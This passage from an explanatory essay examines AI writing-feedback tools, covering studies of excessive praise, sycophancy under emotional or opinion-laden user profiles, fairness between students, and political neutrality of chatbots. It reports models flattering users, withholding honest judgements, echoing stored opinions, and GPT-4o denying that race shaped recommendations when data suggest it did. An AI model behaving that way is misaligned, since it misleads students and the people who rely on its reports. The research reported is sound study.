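This example uses invented values of 1 for the scale, −1 for the intercept and 3 for the slope. A child with an expected ability of 0.2 solves a sum correctly, exceeding expectations by 0.8, so *W* = *σ*(−1 + 2.4) = *σ*(1.4), or about 0.80. An engineer with an expected ability of 0.98 solves the same sum, exceeding expectations by 0.02, so *W* = *σ*(−0.94), or about 0.28. Praise of 0.7 is therefore within bounds for the child but excessive by 0.42 for the engineer.

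Vennemeyer and colleagues estimated the real parameters from their own judgements of 1,000 replies, then tested SYPR on replies they had held back. They report how often a measure scores a randomly chosen excessive reply above a randomly chosen acceptable one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. SYPR scored 0.919, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.700 when asked to judge the replies directly. Two American schoolteachers, each with more than 30 years' experience, judged replies independently. SYPR matched their judgements less well, at 0.843, but still better than GPT-5.4 did.

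The main evaluation covered 13,200 combinations of user, contribution and prompt for each model. The simulated users ranged from a five-year-old to a professor.

| Model | Replies with any praise | Replies with excessive praise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 15.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.1% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.8% | 29.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.2% | 32.3% |

The subject made more difference than the model. Claude gave excessive praise in 41.9 per cent of replies about moral reasoning, but in only 1.3 per cent about economics and 0.3 per cent about chemistry. The rates for moral reasoning were 53.9 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 67.7 per cent for DeepSeek. In one case, a simulated therapist offered little more than "being there seems better than walking away", and Claude called it "a strong, nuanced answer that most people would not arrive at naturally". The researchers' own labels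 showed a smaller but still large gap for Claude, with rates of 29.6 per cent for moral reasoning and 5.7 per cent for chemistry.

A chemistry answer is right or wrong, which leaves a model little room to exaggerate. An essay is more like a moral argument, so feedback on writing is probably among the uses with a higher risk of excessive praise. Asking for an opinion, much as students do when they ask for feedback, also increased excessive praise. When "What do you think?" followed the user's contribution, Qwen's rate rose from 20.4 to 37.7 per cent and Claude's from 10.0 to 13.9 per cent.

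Vennemeyer and colleagues also report that the models' praise barely changes with how much praise users deserve. For GPT-5.4, average warranted praise rose from 0.04 in the lowest tenth of cases to 8.12 in the highest, while actual praise rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. The 8.12 figure is weak evidence because the training data only marked praise as acceptable or excessive, so they couldn't show how much more praise an excellent answer deserved. The figures for the lowest tenth are more informative because they show that GPT-5.4 gave noticeable praise for contributions that warranted almost none.

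### Should praise depend on what we expect of someone?

SYPR allows more praise for the same work when the user is expected to do badly. In the fitted version, the amount of praise allowed depends only on the gap between the quality of the work and that expectation.

There are good reasons to consider expectations when measuring excessive praise. Most people would find it natural to cheer a five-year-old for adding two numbers, but odd to cheer an engineer for it. Research reviewed by Vennemeyer and colleagues also suggests that people interpret praise relative to expectations, and that more praise than the situation calls for can seem patronising or insincere. Including expectations also brings the measure closer to the researchers' judgements. Adding up the praise alone gave an agreement score of 0.851. Taking the quality of the work into account raised the score only to 0.863, and adding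 expected ability raised it to 0.919.

But the judges' instructions encouraged them to consider expectations. The teachers' version said that the same praise could be appropriate or excessive "depending on who the user is". The results show that people can apply such a standard fairly consistently, but not that it is the right standard for a classroom.

Critics of unequal feedback object to this reasoning. Tan and colleagues cite research that links teachers' lowered expectations to stereotypes about students with learning disabilities and English learners, and research in which biased expectations harmed learning. Suppose two students submit equally good essays with a *V* of 0.6. The first student's profile mentions a learning disability, so the estimated ability is 0.3, while the second's is 0.7. With the invented parameters, the first essay warrants praise of about 0.48 and the second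 about 0.21. If a model gives both students praise of 0.45, it has flattered the second one according to SYPR. If it praises only the first student that much, it has flattered neither by the same measure. A school that used SYPR to check for flattery could therefore approve the over-praise of particular groups.

The expectations can also be rather arbitrary. The researchers set a sales worker's expected ability on primary-school maths problems at 0.5, while GPT-5.4 estimated 0.88 from a short description of the same person and 0.97 from a conversation. With the invented parameters, praise of 0.5 for a correct answer would be acceptable if the expected ability were 0.5, but excessive if it were 0.88 or 0.97.

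SYPR does make these assumptions explicit. Vennemeyer and colleagues state that no threshold for excessive praise is value-free, and they let users of the measure change the parameters. Their simulated users differed in age, education and occupation, but not in race or disability. They also tested simulated users whose expected ability was based on past performance, such as answering a quarter of earlier questions correctly. A school could likewise base *E* on a student's past work instead of a label. That would remove the crudest stereotypes, but a student with a weak record would still get more praise for the same essay than one with a strong record. People will disagree about whether that is fair.

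The measure also leaves out criticism, which is the larger concern about unequal feedback. A comment that praises an argument and then demands better evidence can get the same score as one that only praises it. The content of the praise also matters. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) quotes a feedback researcher's warning that praise often draws attention away from the task, but also cites research in which students said they wanted praise to keep them motivated. *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (2026) distinguishes "great job" from a comment that says which sentence strengthened the argument and why. The second comment gives the student useful information, even if it is just as warm.

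### Feelings and opinions in the user's profile

Models can become more agreeable when given information about how a user feels. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models first commented on each post as someone else's story, then received the same text as a message from the user. In one post, a juror had recognised the defendant as a bully from college, kept quiet about it and pushed for a conviction. A model called this highly unethical when judging a third party, but told the user only that disclosing the connection "might have been beneficial".

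When a model had judged the behaviour wrong, it withheld that judgement from the user in 27.7 per cent (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 46.3 per cent (Llama 3.3 70B) of cases. Changes in the opposite direction were much rarer. However, this comparison changes two things at once, because the first prompt asked for an evaluation and the second didn't. A model may therefore have withheld its judgement only because the user didn't ask for it.

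Li and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the user's message the same and adding a note about the user's recent mood. On average, the share of withheld judgements rose by 12.9 percentage points for lonely users, 10.3 for distressed users and 7.8 for joyful users, so much of the effect may come from mentioning any emotion at all. When users shared unpopular opinions instead, negative moods mostly made the models avoid taking a position rather than agree. A student whose profile mentions anxiety might likewise get a kind, thoughtful reply without being told what is wrong with the essay.

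Stored opinions can have an even stronger effect. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models user profiles that included a stated preference, then asked a neutral question on the same topic. One user disliked German idealism and asked how to evaluate Hegel's place in the history of philosophy. GPT-5.4 replied that, given this preference, the main point was probably that Hegel "often seems to turn insight into fog".

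A judge model rated how balanced the replies were, and the researchers converted its ratings to a scale of 0 to 100. Adding a profile lowered GPT-5.4's score from 76.2 to 10.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 55.1 to 0.9. Both models scored well below 100 even without a profile, when they had no stated preference to lean toward, so the judge must have penalised other things as well. The researchers therefore also reversed the stated preferences, for example from favouring one school of thought to favouring its rival. This flipped 94.8 per cent of the tested replies to the opposite position. The test apparently used questions that had already produced sycophantic replies, so the figure doesn't apply to all questions, but it is strong evidence that the stated preference drove these replies.

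Most of this agreement didn't depend on who the user was. Wang and colleagues tested a sample of the questions with 20 different profiles each. At least three-quarters of the profiles produced a sycophantic reply for 57.8 per cent of the questions, while a quarter or fewer did so for only 5.5 per cent. Human annotators rated the replies to these questions slightly more useful with a profile than without one (4.1 against 3.9 out of 5), so a school that relied on user satisfaction would probably not notice the problem.

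## What would it mean for a teaching tool to be neutral between students?

If a tool gives two students different comments on equally good essays, whether it has wronged either of them depends on what it owes them. A common answer is neutrality, meaning that the tool shouldn't favour or disfavour anyone because of who they are. But people who agree on this may have at least four different requirements in mind, and a tool that meets one can easily violate another.

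### Four requirements

The strictest requirement is *identical replies*. The tool must respond in the same way to the same work and the same request, whoever the student is. Because models choose their words partly at random, this has to be a requirement about probabilities:

P(*r* | *x*, *a*) = P(*r* | *x*, *b*) for every reply *r*,

where *x* is the essay together with the student's request, and *a* and *b* are whatever the tool knows about two students. A counterfactual audit tests for exactly this, since any reliable difference between the replies violates it.

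Under a *common standard*, the tool must count the same faults as faults for every student and treat an essay as finished at the same point. It may vary the wording, order and amount of explanation. If two essays have the same six problems, it can raise all six with one student and only two with the other, as long as it raises the remaining four once the second student has dealt with those two.

*Equal benefit* is about what students get from the tool, and can mean equal quality or equal learning. Equal quality means that a good teacher who knew both students would judge the replies equally useful to them. Equal learning means that both students improve by the same amount. A tool can achieve equal quality without equal learning, because one student may be too tired to use an excellent comment.

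*Impersonal feedback* comments only on the text, as in "The second paragraph makes a claim without evidence." It never addresses the writer, so it contains no "you" and no encouragement.

### Four students

Suppose four students ask for comments on a letter to their principal. One has dyslexia and misspells many words. Another is an English learner who asks for help with her argument. The tool knows nothing about the third student except race. The fourth student's profile includes the word "unmotivated". The table shows what each requirement would probably lead to.

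| Student | Identical replies | Common standard | Equal benefit | Impersonal feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has dyslexia | The usual list of misspellings | The usual judgement, with misspellings grouped by pattern and explained in short steps | Perhaps much more help than others get | Corrections without reassurance |
| English learner asking about her argument | Comments on the argument, as for anyone who asked | The same, perhaps with words like "counterargument" explained | Perhaps language help that she didn't ask for | Comments on the argument, without addressing her |
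| Known only by race | The usual comments | The usual comments | Perhaps different treatment, to make up for unequal schooling | The usual comments, without "you" |
| Described as unmotivated | The usual list of criticisms | The usual criticisms, one at a time | Whatever gets the student to revise | A list of criticisms and no reason to care about them |

The student with dyslexia is the best argument against identical replies, because twenty spelling corrections in a dense paragraph might help a fluent reader and be nearly useless to her. A flight of stairs is likewise the same for everyone, but a wheelchair user can't climb it. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) describes how the American disability movement of the 1970s pointed out that ordinary buses, buildings and sidewalks kept many disabled people out of public life, mostly through neglect rather than intent. A common standard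 is also a problem in the student's case, because if the assignment counts spelling, she is penalised for the very thing that her disability affects. The school has to decide whether the letter is a test of spelling, since that can't be settled by a principle of neutrality.

Requiring identical replies works much better for the English learner, because her request is part of *x*. This requirement rules out the shift in focus from argument to language that her label caused in the essay study. Requiring equal learning could justify that shift, because if verb errors hold her back most, a tool that aims at equal gains might correct her verbs and neglect her question. A good teacher might mention the verbs briefly at the end, but would still answer the question.

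If a tool knows only a student's race, applying a common standard means giving him the usual comments, because race alone is no evidence that he needs a different kind of help. A tool that must equalise results might give him different comments. If Black students in a district have had worse schooling, it has a reason to treat them differently as a group, even though this student may have had excellent teachers. Some knowledge about groups is useful even when the tool doesn't know which group a student belongs to. For example, it can give everyone the mix of criticism, high standards and reassurance that Black students responded well to in the experiments by Cohen, Steele and Ross.

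Unmotivated students are the hardest case for impersonal feedback, because if they don't care about the letter, they may need a person, or something like one, to take an interest in it. Tan and colleagues cite research in which learners preferred feedback that showed knowledge of their work. Leaving out "you" would remove phrases like "girls like us", but the tool could still impersonally correct grammar for one group of students and question evidence for another.

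Another problem with equal learning is that a tool could achieve it by teaching the strongest students less, which few people would want. Equal learning also depends on much that the tool doesn't control. As the Maryland trial suggests, a tutor that answers everyone the same way might still set some students back more than others. Equal quality is a more reasonable standard, but someone has to judge which replies are equally useful.

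A common standard is therefore the most defensible of the four, at least for feedback on writing. Its weakness is that giving students different help can turn into expecting less of some of them. If a tool tells a student about two problems in a draft and never mentions the others, it has lowered the standard for that student, even if the feedback is kind.

### Evidence of need and group labels

Many teachers would go further and say that identical treatment is unfair. Feedback is supposed to help a student improve, and what helps depends on what the student already knows and can use. The same comment will therefore help some students more than others, and building a tool that doesn't adapt when it could means choosing to help some of them less. Tan and colleagues accept much of this, writing that a teaching approach that varies with the student may be preferable to "pedagogical 'blindness'",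 as long as developers make it explicit and answer for it. FutureEd's *AI Essay Feedback Differs by Student Race and Gender, Study Finds* adds that many educators believe acknowledging students' identities and experiences can make them more engaged at school.

The usual reply is that this argument supports responding to the individual learner, but not to a group label. An essay full of tense errors is evidence that its writer needs help with tenses, while the label "English learner" is only evidence of what people with that label tend to need.

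This reply is mostly right, but labels do contain some information. Suppose that 60 per cent of the English learners in a school need help with verb tenses, compared with 20 per cent of other students (these numbers are invented). Before reading an essay, a tool would have good reason to predict tense errors from an English learner. Then the student hands in an essay with no tense errors. Suppose that students who need help write such an essay 5 per cent of the time, and students who don't need it do so 80 per cent of the time. The essay then divides the odds that a student needs help by 16. For the English learner, the chance falls from 60 per cent to about 9, and for another student with a clean essay it falls from 20 per cent to under 2. The label made a difference of 40 percentage points before the tool read the essay and about 7 points afterwards, and that remaining difference hardly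 justifies a page of comments on grammar.

Labels also have different origins. A disability designation normally follows an assessment of the student, so it partly records individual need. "Unmotivated" may record one teacher's impression of a student who was bored or unhappy. A racial label isn't based on any assessment of the student's writing. When a label suggests a need that the essay can't confirm, such as trouble reading long comments, the tool can offer a shorter version of its comments and let the student decide.

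### When should a model distinguish between groups?

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 37 tests of fairness in language models and finds that 32 assume a fair model ignores group membership. It argues that this assumption is sometimes wrong. For example, if a clothing store bans headgear for its staff, a model that treats a baseball cap and a hijab alike gets American law wrong. The store can refuse to let an applicant wear the cap, but it must make reasonable accommodations for religious practice, which can include allowing the hijab.

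The researchers put together eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set, the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them the same. In the first half, let *A* be the number of questions on which a model picks the right group, *B* the number on which it picks the wrong one, and *C* the number on which it sees no difference. In the second half, let *F* be the number on which it draws a distinction that it shouldn't. The two measures are

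difference awareness = *A* / (*A* + *B* + *C*) and contextual awareness = *A* / (*A* + *F*).

A model with *A* = 600, *B* = 100, *C* = 300 and *F* = 200 scores 0.60 on the first and 0.75 on the second. It misses many real differences, but when it draws a distinction, the situation usually calls for one. Guessing would score one third on both.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two established fairness tests, but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Telling models to be unbiased lowered difference awareness in nearly every case, even on matters of fact. For instance, a model that correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was after being told to be unbiased. Prompts that encouraged models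 to notice differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness. So no single instruction got the models to make distinctions only where they should.

None of the questions is about teaching, and all of these models are now old. Half of the sets depend on values that people dispute. One is about whether there should be a greater effort to recruit management analysts from particular groups, and an opponent of affirmative action would call the "difference-aware" answer a mistake. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that people choose the sets that fit their values and uses.

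Their argument still matters for classroom audits. They separate tests about facts and tests about stated values from tests that only record an association, such as which jobs a model gives to women in a story. Tests of associations help find places to investigate, but they don't specify the right result. An audit of essay feedback has the same limit. It can establish that the word "family" is more frequent in comments to students labelled Hispanic, but somebody still has to argue that it shouldn't be. A classroom version of the new measures would need some questions whose answers differ between students under the school's own rules, such as "Who may use a spellchecker in this exam?" It would also need questions such as "Who should be told that a claim lacks evidence?", where the answer is the same for every student whose claim lacks it.

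To judge when differences are fair, Wang and colleagues suggest the philosopher John Rawls's principle that inequalities should be to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. This principle supports extra help for the student with dyslexia. It is less useful for deciding what a comment should say, because a model can easily write comments for every student, so helping one doesn't deprive another. But each student's attention is limited, and if praise replaces criticism in a comment to a disadvantaged student, it harms the person the principle was supposed to favour.

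### Stereotype or personalization?

Differences are harder to judge when no rule requires them and a model introduces them based on a guess about what someone would like. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) had seven models recommend universities and neighbourhoods to simulated American users, in about 120,000 requests. Some users stated their race ("keep in mind, I am Black"). Others only hinted at it, for example by mentioning that they volunteered for an organisation that mainly serves Black communities, or by writing in a dialect. A third group gave no sign of it. The researchers then looked up what share of people in each recommended place were of the user's race.

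When users stated their race, this share rose clearly for every group except white users. It rose less when they mentioned something associated with a group, and dialect alone had little effect. Kantharuban and colleagues think someone who brings up their race while asking for a neighbourhood probably wants it taken into account, while someone who mentions a charity associated with a group probably doesn't, and may not belong to the group at all. On this view, the same list of neighbourhoods can be personalization for one user and a stereotype for another, so nobody can tell which it is from the list alone.

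Even personalization that a user invites can be crude. When Black users stated their race, Llama 3.1 70B recommended neighbourhoods that contained only 7.8 per cent of the Black population of the study's three cities, while Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended neighbourhoods that contained more than half. Models also told Black users about agricultural programmes and Asian users about science and engineering.

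The researchers also asked the models afterwards whether race had influenced the recommendations. When users gave no sign of their identity, GPT-4o recommended neighbourhoods that were 12.5 per cent Black on average. For Black users, the figure was 35.6 per cent when the model acknowledged that race had played a part and 15.9 per cent when it denied it. The difference between 15.9 and 12.5 per cent is small but statistically significant, so a denial didn't guarantee that race had played no part.

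Kantharuban and colleagues describe two imperfect options when it is unclear whether a user wants a model to consider their identity. If the model uses identity, it may steer people by race, in a country where banks and landlords long did the same. If it ignores identity, it may serve people worse when they don't fit its default assumptions. Ideally, they write, a model would use identity only when the user wants that and otherwise rely on neutral assumptions. It would also be open about which it had done.

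The first part of this ideal is fairly demanding in a school. The English learner who asks about her argument has expressed a wish. But the school put the labels in a learning platform's records for its own purposes, and a student may not know that the tool can use them. By this test, most of the changes in the essay study were not personalization that the student had agreed to.

### The default is a choice too

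The second part of the ideal works only if there are neutral assumptions to fall back on, and the same study gives reason to doubt that there are. White users got nearly the same recommendations whether or not they revealed their race. With GPT-4o, the recommended neighbourhoods were 39.2 per cent white when users gave no sign of identity, and 39.3 per cent white when white users revealed their race but the model denied using it. Kantharuban and colleagues conclude that the default already fits white users best. The models may instead have ignored race when white users revealed it, since they almost never acknowledged considering it. In either case, white users lost nothing by leaving out their race, while other users had to reveal theirs to get recommendations that reflected it.

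A rule that every student gets the same reply therefore doesn't settle what that reply should be. Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* gives the example of early colour film, which captured light skin well and darker skin poorly. Photo laboratories calibrated their colours with a card that showed a white woman. Every customer could buy the same film, but it worked better for people with light skin.

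In writing feedback, the closest equivalent to that card is standard academic English. Tan and colleagues cite research finding that language models privilege it, and they call the prompt that doesn't describe the student "an unnamed institutional default". Suppose a student writes, "My cousin be tutoring kids after school." In African American English, this "be" correctly means that the cousin tutors regularly. A tool could mark it as an error, explain that letters to a principal usually use standard English, or leave it alone. Each of these responses treats some way of writing as normal, even if the tool responds to every student in the same way.

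There are good reasons to pick standard English. Examiners and employers expect it, and a school that never taught it would put its students at a disadvantage. But the school can explain to students that it has adopted a standard for this assignment, rather than present one variety of English as correct and the others as mistakes. The imagined reader of the comments is also a choice, and a default written for a fluent, confident student who reads long paragraphs easily will suit that student best. Tan and colleagues object that most platforms don't disclose how they prompt their models or what their teaching priorities are, so teachers can't tell what default they have bought. In FutureEd's article, Tan suggests that people, not the model, should decide how to teach.

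### Are tools neutral, and only their uses good or bad?

One could accept all of this and still insist that the tool itself is neutral, because people wrote the defaults and people decide how to use them. *On Guns and other Devices* illustrates this old view of technology with the American gun lobby's slogan, "Guns don't kill people, people kill people", and contrasts it with the idea that a society where guns circulate freely differs from one that strictly controls them.

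Joseph Pitt wrote the best-known philosophical defence of neutrality. In *Technology and Neutrality*, Heyndels (2023) reconstructs his argument from two premises: an artifact can embody a moral value only if people can identify the value in it empirically, and they never can. Pitt argues that the blueprint of a bridge contains heights and distances, but nobody can point to a value in it.

Bridges are also Winner's most famous example. He argues that Robert Moses, who built much of twentieth-century New York's infrastructure, made the overpasses on Long Island's parkways too low for buses. He says this kept poor and Black New Yorkers, who relied on buses, away from the public park at Jones Beach. Historians dispute the story, but Heyndels points out that even a possible counterexample would refute Pitt's claim that artifacts *cannot* embody values. Winner's main point is that the height of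 the bridge determines, before anyone drives there, who can reach the beach. People who discuss only how others use a tool will overlook this.

Miller argues that at least some values are easy to identify in artifacts that carry messages, since anyone can read the value of safety off a "danger" sign. Heyndels doesn't think this refutes Pitt, who can answer that the metal has no meaning in itself and that readers supply it. Heyndels objects instead that a sign or a bridge is more than a physical object. People make artifacts to do something, and researchers can find out what an artifact does in much the same way as biologists find out what a heart does. A sea dike protects people from floods, and in that sense it embodies the value of safety.

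These positions differ more clearly when the tool talks to its user. Suppose a comment reads, "Let's try something easier." Pitt's defender can say that the pixels carry no values, but neither does the ink in a teacher's handwritten insult. The defender would attribute the insult's value to the teacher who chose the words, but no teacher chose the words of this comment. That leaves the meaning of the sentence, which implies that the reader would struggle with something harder. Some philosophers doubt that a system without intentions can produce meaningful sentences. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) defends the ordinary view that it can, and treats questions about the language as largely separate from questions about the system. If that is right, the comment conveys a low expectation of the student regardless of what happens inside the model.

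*Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (Swoboda and Lauwaert, 2024) disputes a different part of Pitt's argument. Pitt connects values with decisions, and a bridge makes no decisions. But an AI system that acts on its own has to rank options to choose between them. A feedback tool is a modest example, since it "chooses" to praise or criticise a sentence only in the sense that one continuation is more probable. Pitt could reply that the ranking comes from the developers and the people who rated replies during training, so the values are theirs. That is plausible, but it locates the values in how the tool was made rather than in how it is used, which is close to Winner's argument.

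The essay study makes it especially hard to attribute unequal treatment to how a tool is used. A teacher who wants the best for two students could press the same button for their identical essays and get different comments when their profiles differ. The teacher's action and intention are the same in both cases, so neither can explain the difference.

Perhaps nobody else intended the difference either. Heyndels thinks that harmful functions can make an artifact value-laden even if no one intended them. For example, if a school picks students for an advanced class by their revised essays, comments that draw some students away from evidence help to sort them. But almost any regular side effect could count as a function in this broad sense, and Heyndels notes that philosophers often criticise the notion for including too much.

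Part of the dispute is about whom to blame. Pitt worries that people who blame the machine will excuse themselves. Miller answers that makers can excuse themselves just as easily by calling their product a neutral instrument. Garvey (2026), in *Generative AI is not just a tool for learning*, sees this happening in universities, where the word "tool" puts responsibility on the user and draws attention away from the companies that design and sell the systems. In a school, a teacher could forward comments without reading them and blame the tool, while the company that sold it without checking what it writes to whom could call it neutral. Williams (2026), in *On Bullshit Engines' Politics*, applies Winner's ideas to AI and argues that changing such systems requires understanding which values they reproduce.

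A teaching tool can embody values and still be neutral between students. A tool that holds every student to the same standard embodies a view of good writing and a view of fairness, and its view of fairness makes it neutral between students. Pitt claims that no artifact can embody values. Swoboda and Lauwaert point out that if this were true, any attempt to build values into an AI system would be futile. A school could then only hope that the tool's users were fair-minded.

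## Can a teaching tool be neutral on contested questions?

Suppose a student writing about democracy asks a feedback tool whether sixteen-year-olds should be allowed to vote. If the tool told everyone in the class to support the change, it would be neutral between students but not between views. Teachers have long faced the same problem.

### Four positions for teachers

In 1986, the education researcher Thomas Kelly described four approaches a teacher can take to controversial issues. Under *exclusive neutrality*, the teacher keeps such issues out of the classroom. Under *exclusive partiality*, she tries to persuade students of the view she considers right. Under *neutral impartiality*, students discuss the competing views and the teacher makes sure each gets a fair hearing but never reveals her own. Under *committed impartiality*, which Kelly preferred, the discussion is just as fair, but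 the teacher also says what she thinks and lets students criticise it.

Kelly's scheme separates hiding one's view from treating all views fairly. A teacher who never reveals her opinion on lowering the voting age to sixteen can still give three strong arguments against it and one weak one for it. A colleague who openly supports the change may present the opposing case well enough to persuade half the class. The usual worry about teachers sharing their views is that students will adopt, or pretend to adopt, the opinion of the person who marks their work.

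Impartiality makes sense only for open questions, and people disagree about which questions are open. On one view, a question is open if many people disagree about it. The philosopher Michael Hand objects that teachers would then have to present a well-supported claim as undecided whenever enough people rejected it. He holds that a question is open only if people can reasonably hold opposing views on it. Others decide by the basic values of a democracy, and would let a teacher treat racial equality as settled even if some parents disagree.

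In England, the Education Act 1996 forbids state schools to promote partisan political views in their teaching. When political issues come up, schools must take reasonable steps to offer pupils a balanced presentation of opposing views. In a 2007 case about Al Gore's climate film *An Inconvenient Truth*, a High Court judge took "balanced" to mean fair and dispassionate, and let schools show the film with guidance notes about its errors. Government guidance from 2022 treats the science of climate change as fact, which schools needn't balance with misinformation, but says that the choice of remedies may be a political issue. The duty falls on the school, so a school that uses a chatbot in lessons presumably still has to ensure that pupils get a balanced picture.

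### Which position could a model take?

Developers can imitate all four positions. Refusing political questions is exclusive neutrality, and it makes a tool little use in a civics lesson. Gab, a right-wing social network, advertises a model with conservative principles, which sounds like exclusive partiality. Most large companies aim for neutral impartiality. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes training Claude to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal.

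Committed impartiality suits a model less well than a teacher. Students can ask a teacher what changed her mind, notice when she applies a principle inconsistently and allow for her background. A model's "opinion" might come from its training text, from raters or from a hidden system prompt, and the reasons it gives may have nothing to do with how it reached the answer. Students will also have another teacher next year, while a popular model can give the same opinion to millions of them.

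Impartiality is therefore probably the best default for a teaching tool, but Anthropic's version needs some adjustment for schools. Under another of Claude's training traits, it isn't the model's place "to push humans to challenge their perspectives". That may suit an adult who wants information, but a student whose essay ignores the main objection to its argument needs someone to point this out.

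### Is full neutrality impossible?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They give several reasons why no model can achieve it:

- The idea of neutrality itself affirms certain values, such as tolerance and civility.
- The political spectrum has no neutral point, because the moderate views between left and right are also political positions.
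- Doing nothing favours whichever side is already stronger.
- Nobody could confirm that a model was neutral, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden.
- Models learn from text and ratings produced by people with political biases.
- Models choose words partly at random, so one that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer.

Some of these premises don't fully support the claim in the title. A model might be neutral even if nobody can confirm it, and better methods could reduce the problems with training. The point about moderate views counts against a tool that always recommends a compromise, such as votes at seventeen, but not against one that sets out the arguments and recommends nothing. However, even that tool has to choose which arguments to include and whether to call sixteen-year-olds "children" or "young people", and no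 choice will seem neutral to everyone. Fisher and colleagues accept that a narrower kind of neutrality may be possible for people who already share values such as tolerance.

They also think neutrality is worth pursuing because, as the philosopher Joseph Raz argued, it can be a matter of degree. They propose eight ways to approximate it at three levels: a single reply, a system's behaviour as a whole, and all the AI systems in use. The table applies them to the question about the voting age.

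| Level | Approximation | What the student gets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | Refusal | No answer | She may miss information she needs |
| Reply | Avoidance | A related fact, such as the current voting age | It can frustrate her or seem to endorse the current rule |
| Reply | Reasonable pluralism | Every reasonable view, with arguments | Someone must decide what is reasonable, and weak views may look strong |
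| Reply | Output transparency | A one-sided answer with a label that says so | The answer may still sway her |
| System | Uniform neutrality | The same answer as everyone else | It ignores her particular needs |
| System | Reflective neutrality | An answer that matches her own politics | It reinforces what she already believes |
| System | System transparency | An answer from a tool with documented leanings | The leanings remain |
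| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | A choice of tools with different leanings | Contradictory answers may confuse her |

Uniform neutrality is close to requiring identical replies for all students. Reflective neutrality is the opposite, and is neutral only in that the developer doesn't impose one view on everybody. Reflective neutrality is hard to defend in a school, where students should meet arguments they don't already accept. Diversity between systems won't help much if the school buys only one system.

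Reasonable pluralism comes closest to what an impartial teacher does, but a tool can apply it to the wrong questions. Fisher and colleagues asked models about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The researchers considered these questions settled and thought they called for direct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, instead gave a range of views in 68.8 per cent of its replies and avoided the question in another 16.7 per cent.

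### Letting each side judge the answer

Stray, a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, proposes in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) that the people on each side decide whether an answer is fair. Stray rejects two simpler standards. Developers could train a model to have no effect on anyone's opinions, but this would reward the model for hiding good arguments, or even lying, to stop people from changing their minds, which would be absurd in a school. Developers could also tell a model to stick to the facts, but a model can mislead people using only true statements if it leaves out inconvenient ones.

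Stray's own standard is *maximum equal approval*. Researchers show an answer to people on each side of a debate and ask whether it fairly includes their view, among others. The best answer has the highest approval that is equal on all sides. By this standard, an answer about changing the voting age that satisfies 55 per cent of each side is better than one that satisfies 80 per cent of supporters and 30 per cent of opponents (these numbers are invented).

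Taken literally, the rule can reject an answer that both sides prefer. If 62 per cent of supporters and 60 per cent of opponents approved of a new answer, both sides would like it better than the winner, but the two-point difference would rule it out. Choosing the answer with the highest approval on its less satisfied side would avoid this problem. That version is compatible with Stray's aim of the highest approval "that all sides can reach simultaneously".

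Someone must also decide who the sides are. Stray would include positions that many people hold, or perhaps ones that affect many people. Inclusion would then depend partly on how many people hold a position, so Hand's objection applies here too. Stray replies that the method treats people as equals, not their ideas, and that sides which care about accuracy won't approve of a sloppy answer. But a badly misinformed side may reject an accurate one. On the most divisive questions, Stray expects that even the best answer might win only 20 per cent approval from each side. In a classroom, the people judging the answer would also be different from those reading it. Committed campaigners on both sides may approve of an answer that is too long or difficult for an undecided thirteen-year-old.

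### Seeming neutral and being accurate

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall have surveyed Americans on about the scale Stray's proposal would need. They asked 24 models 30 political questions, such as whether to keep the death penalty, and had 10,007 people make about 180,000 assessments of the answers. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that on 18 of the questions, users perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived this slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. The perceived slant was strongest for OpenAI and a quarter as strong for Google, whose average was statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

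Users rated answers as less slanted and better when researchers prompted the models to be neutral. These answers more often contained words such as "complex", "careful" and "sides". An answer can include these words and still leave out the best argument for one side, so a lower rating for slant doesn't guarantee better coverage.

The ratings also don't measure accuracy. Hall told Harrison that an answer users consider neutral may be factually wrong, and a correct one may look biased. If the evidence favours one side, a tool could reduce its perceived slant by making the evidence sound weaker than it is. Hall also warned that neutral answers could reinforce the status quo, much as Fisher and colleagues argue that inaction can.

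Large surveys are too expensive to repeat for every new model, so Stray hopes to train a model to predict what each side would say. But in 2025, Hall said that AI couldn't yet predict users' perceptions accurately. Companies that use one model to grade another's answers for political bias therefore need to check the grades against human judgements.

### Slanted compared with what?

In June 2026, the Washington Post asked newer models the same kind of questions, and a reporter classified the arguments in each answer as left-leaning, right-leaning or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers and only right-leaning ones once. Google's Gemini gave both in more than 90 per cent. Grok, which Elon Musk promotes as "anti-woke", gave more right-leaning answers than any other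 model, but gave wholly left-leaning ones even more often. Even Gab's conservative model gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones, so a developer's declared position may be a poor guide to what a tool writes.

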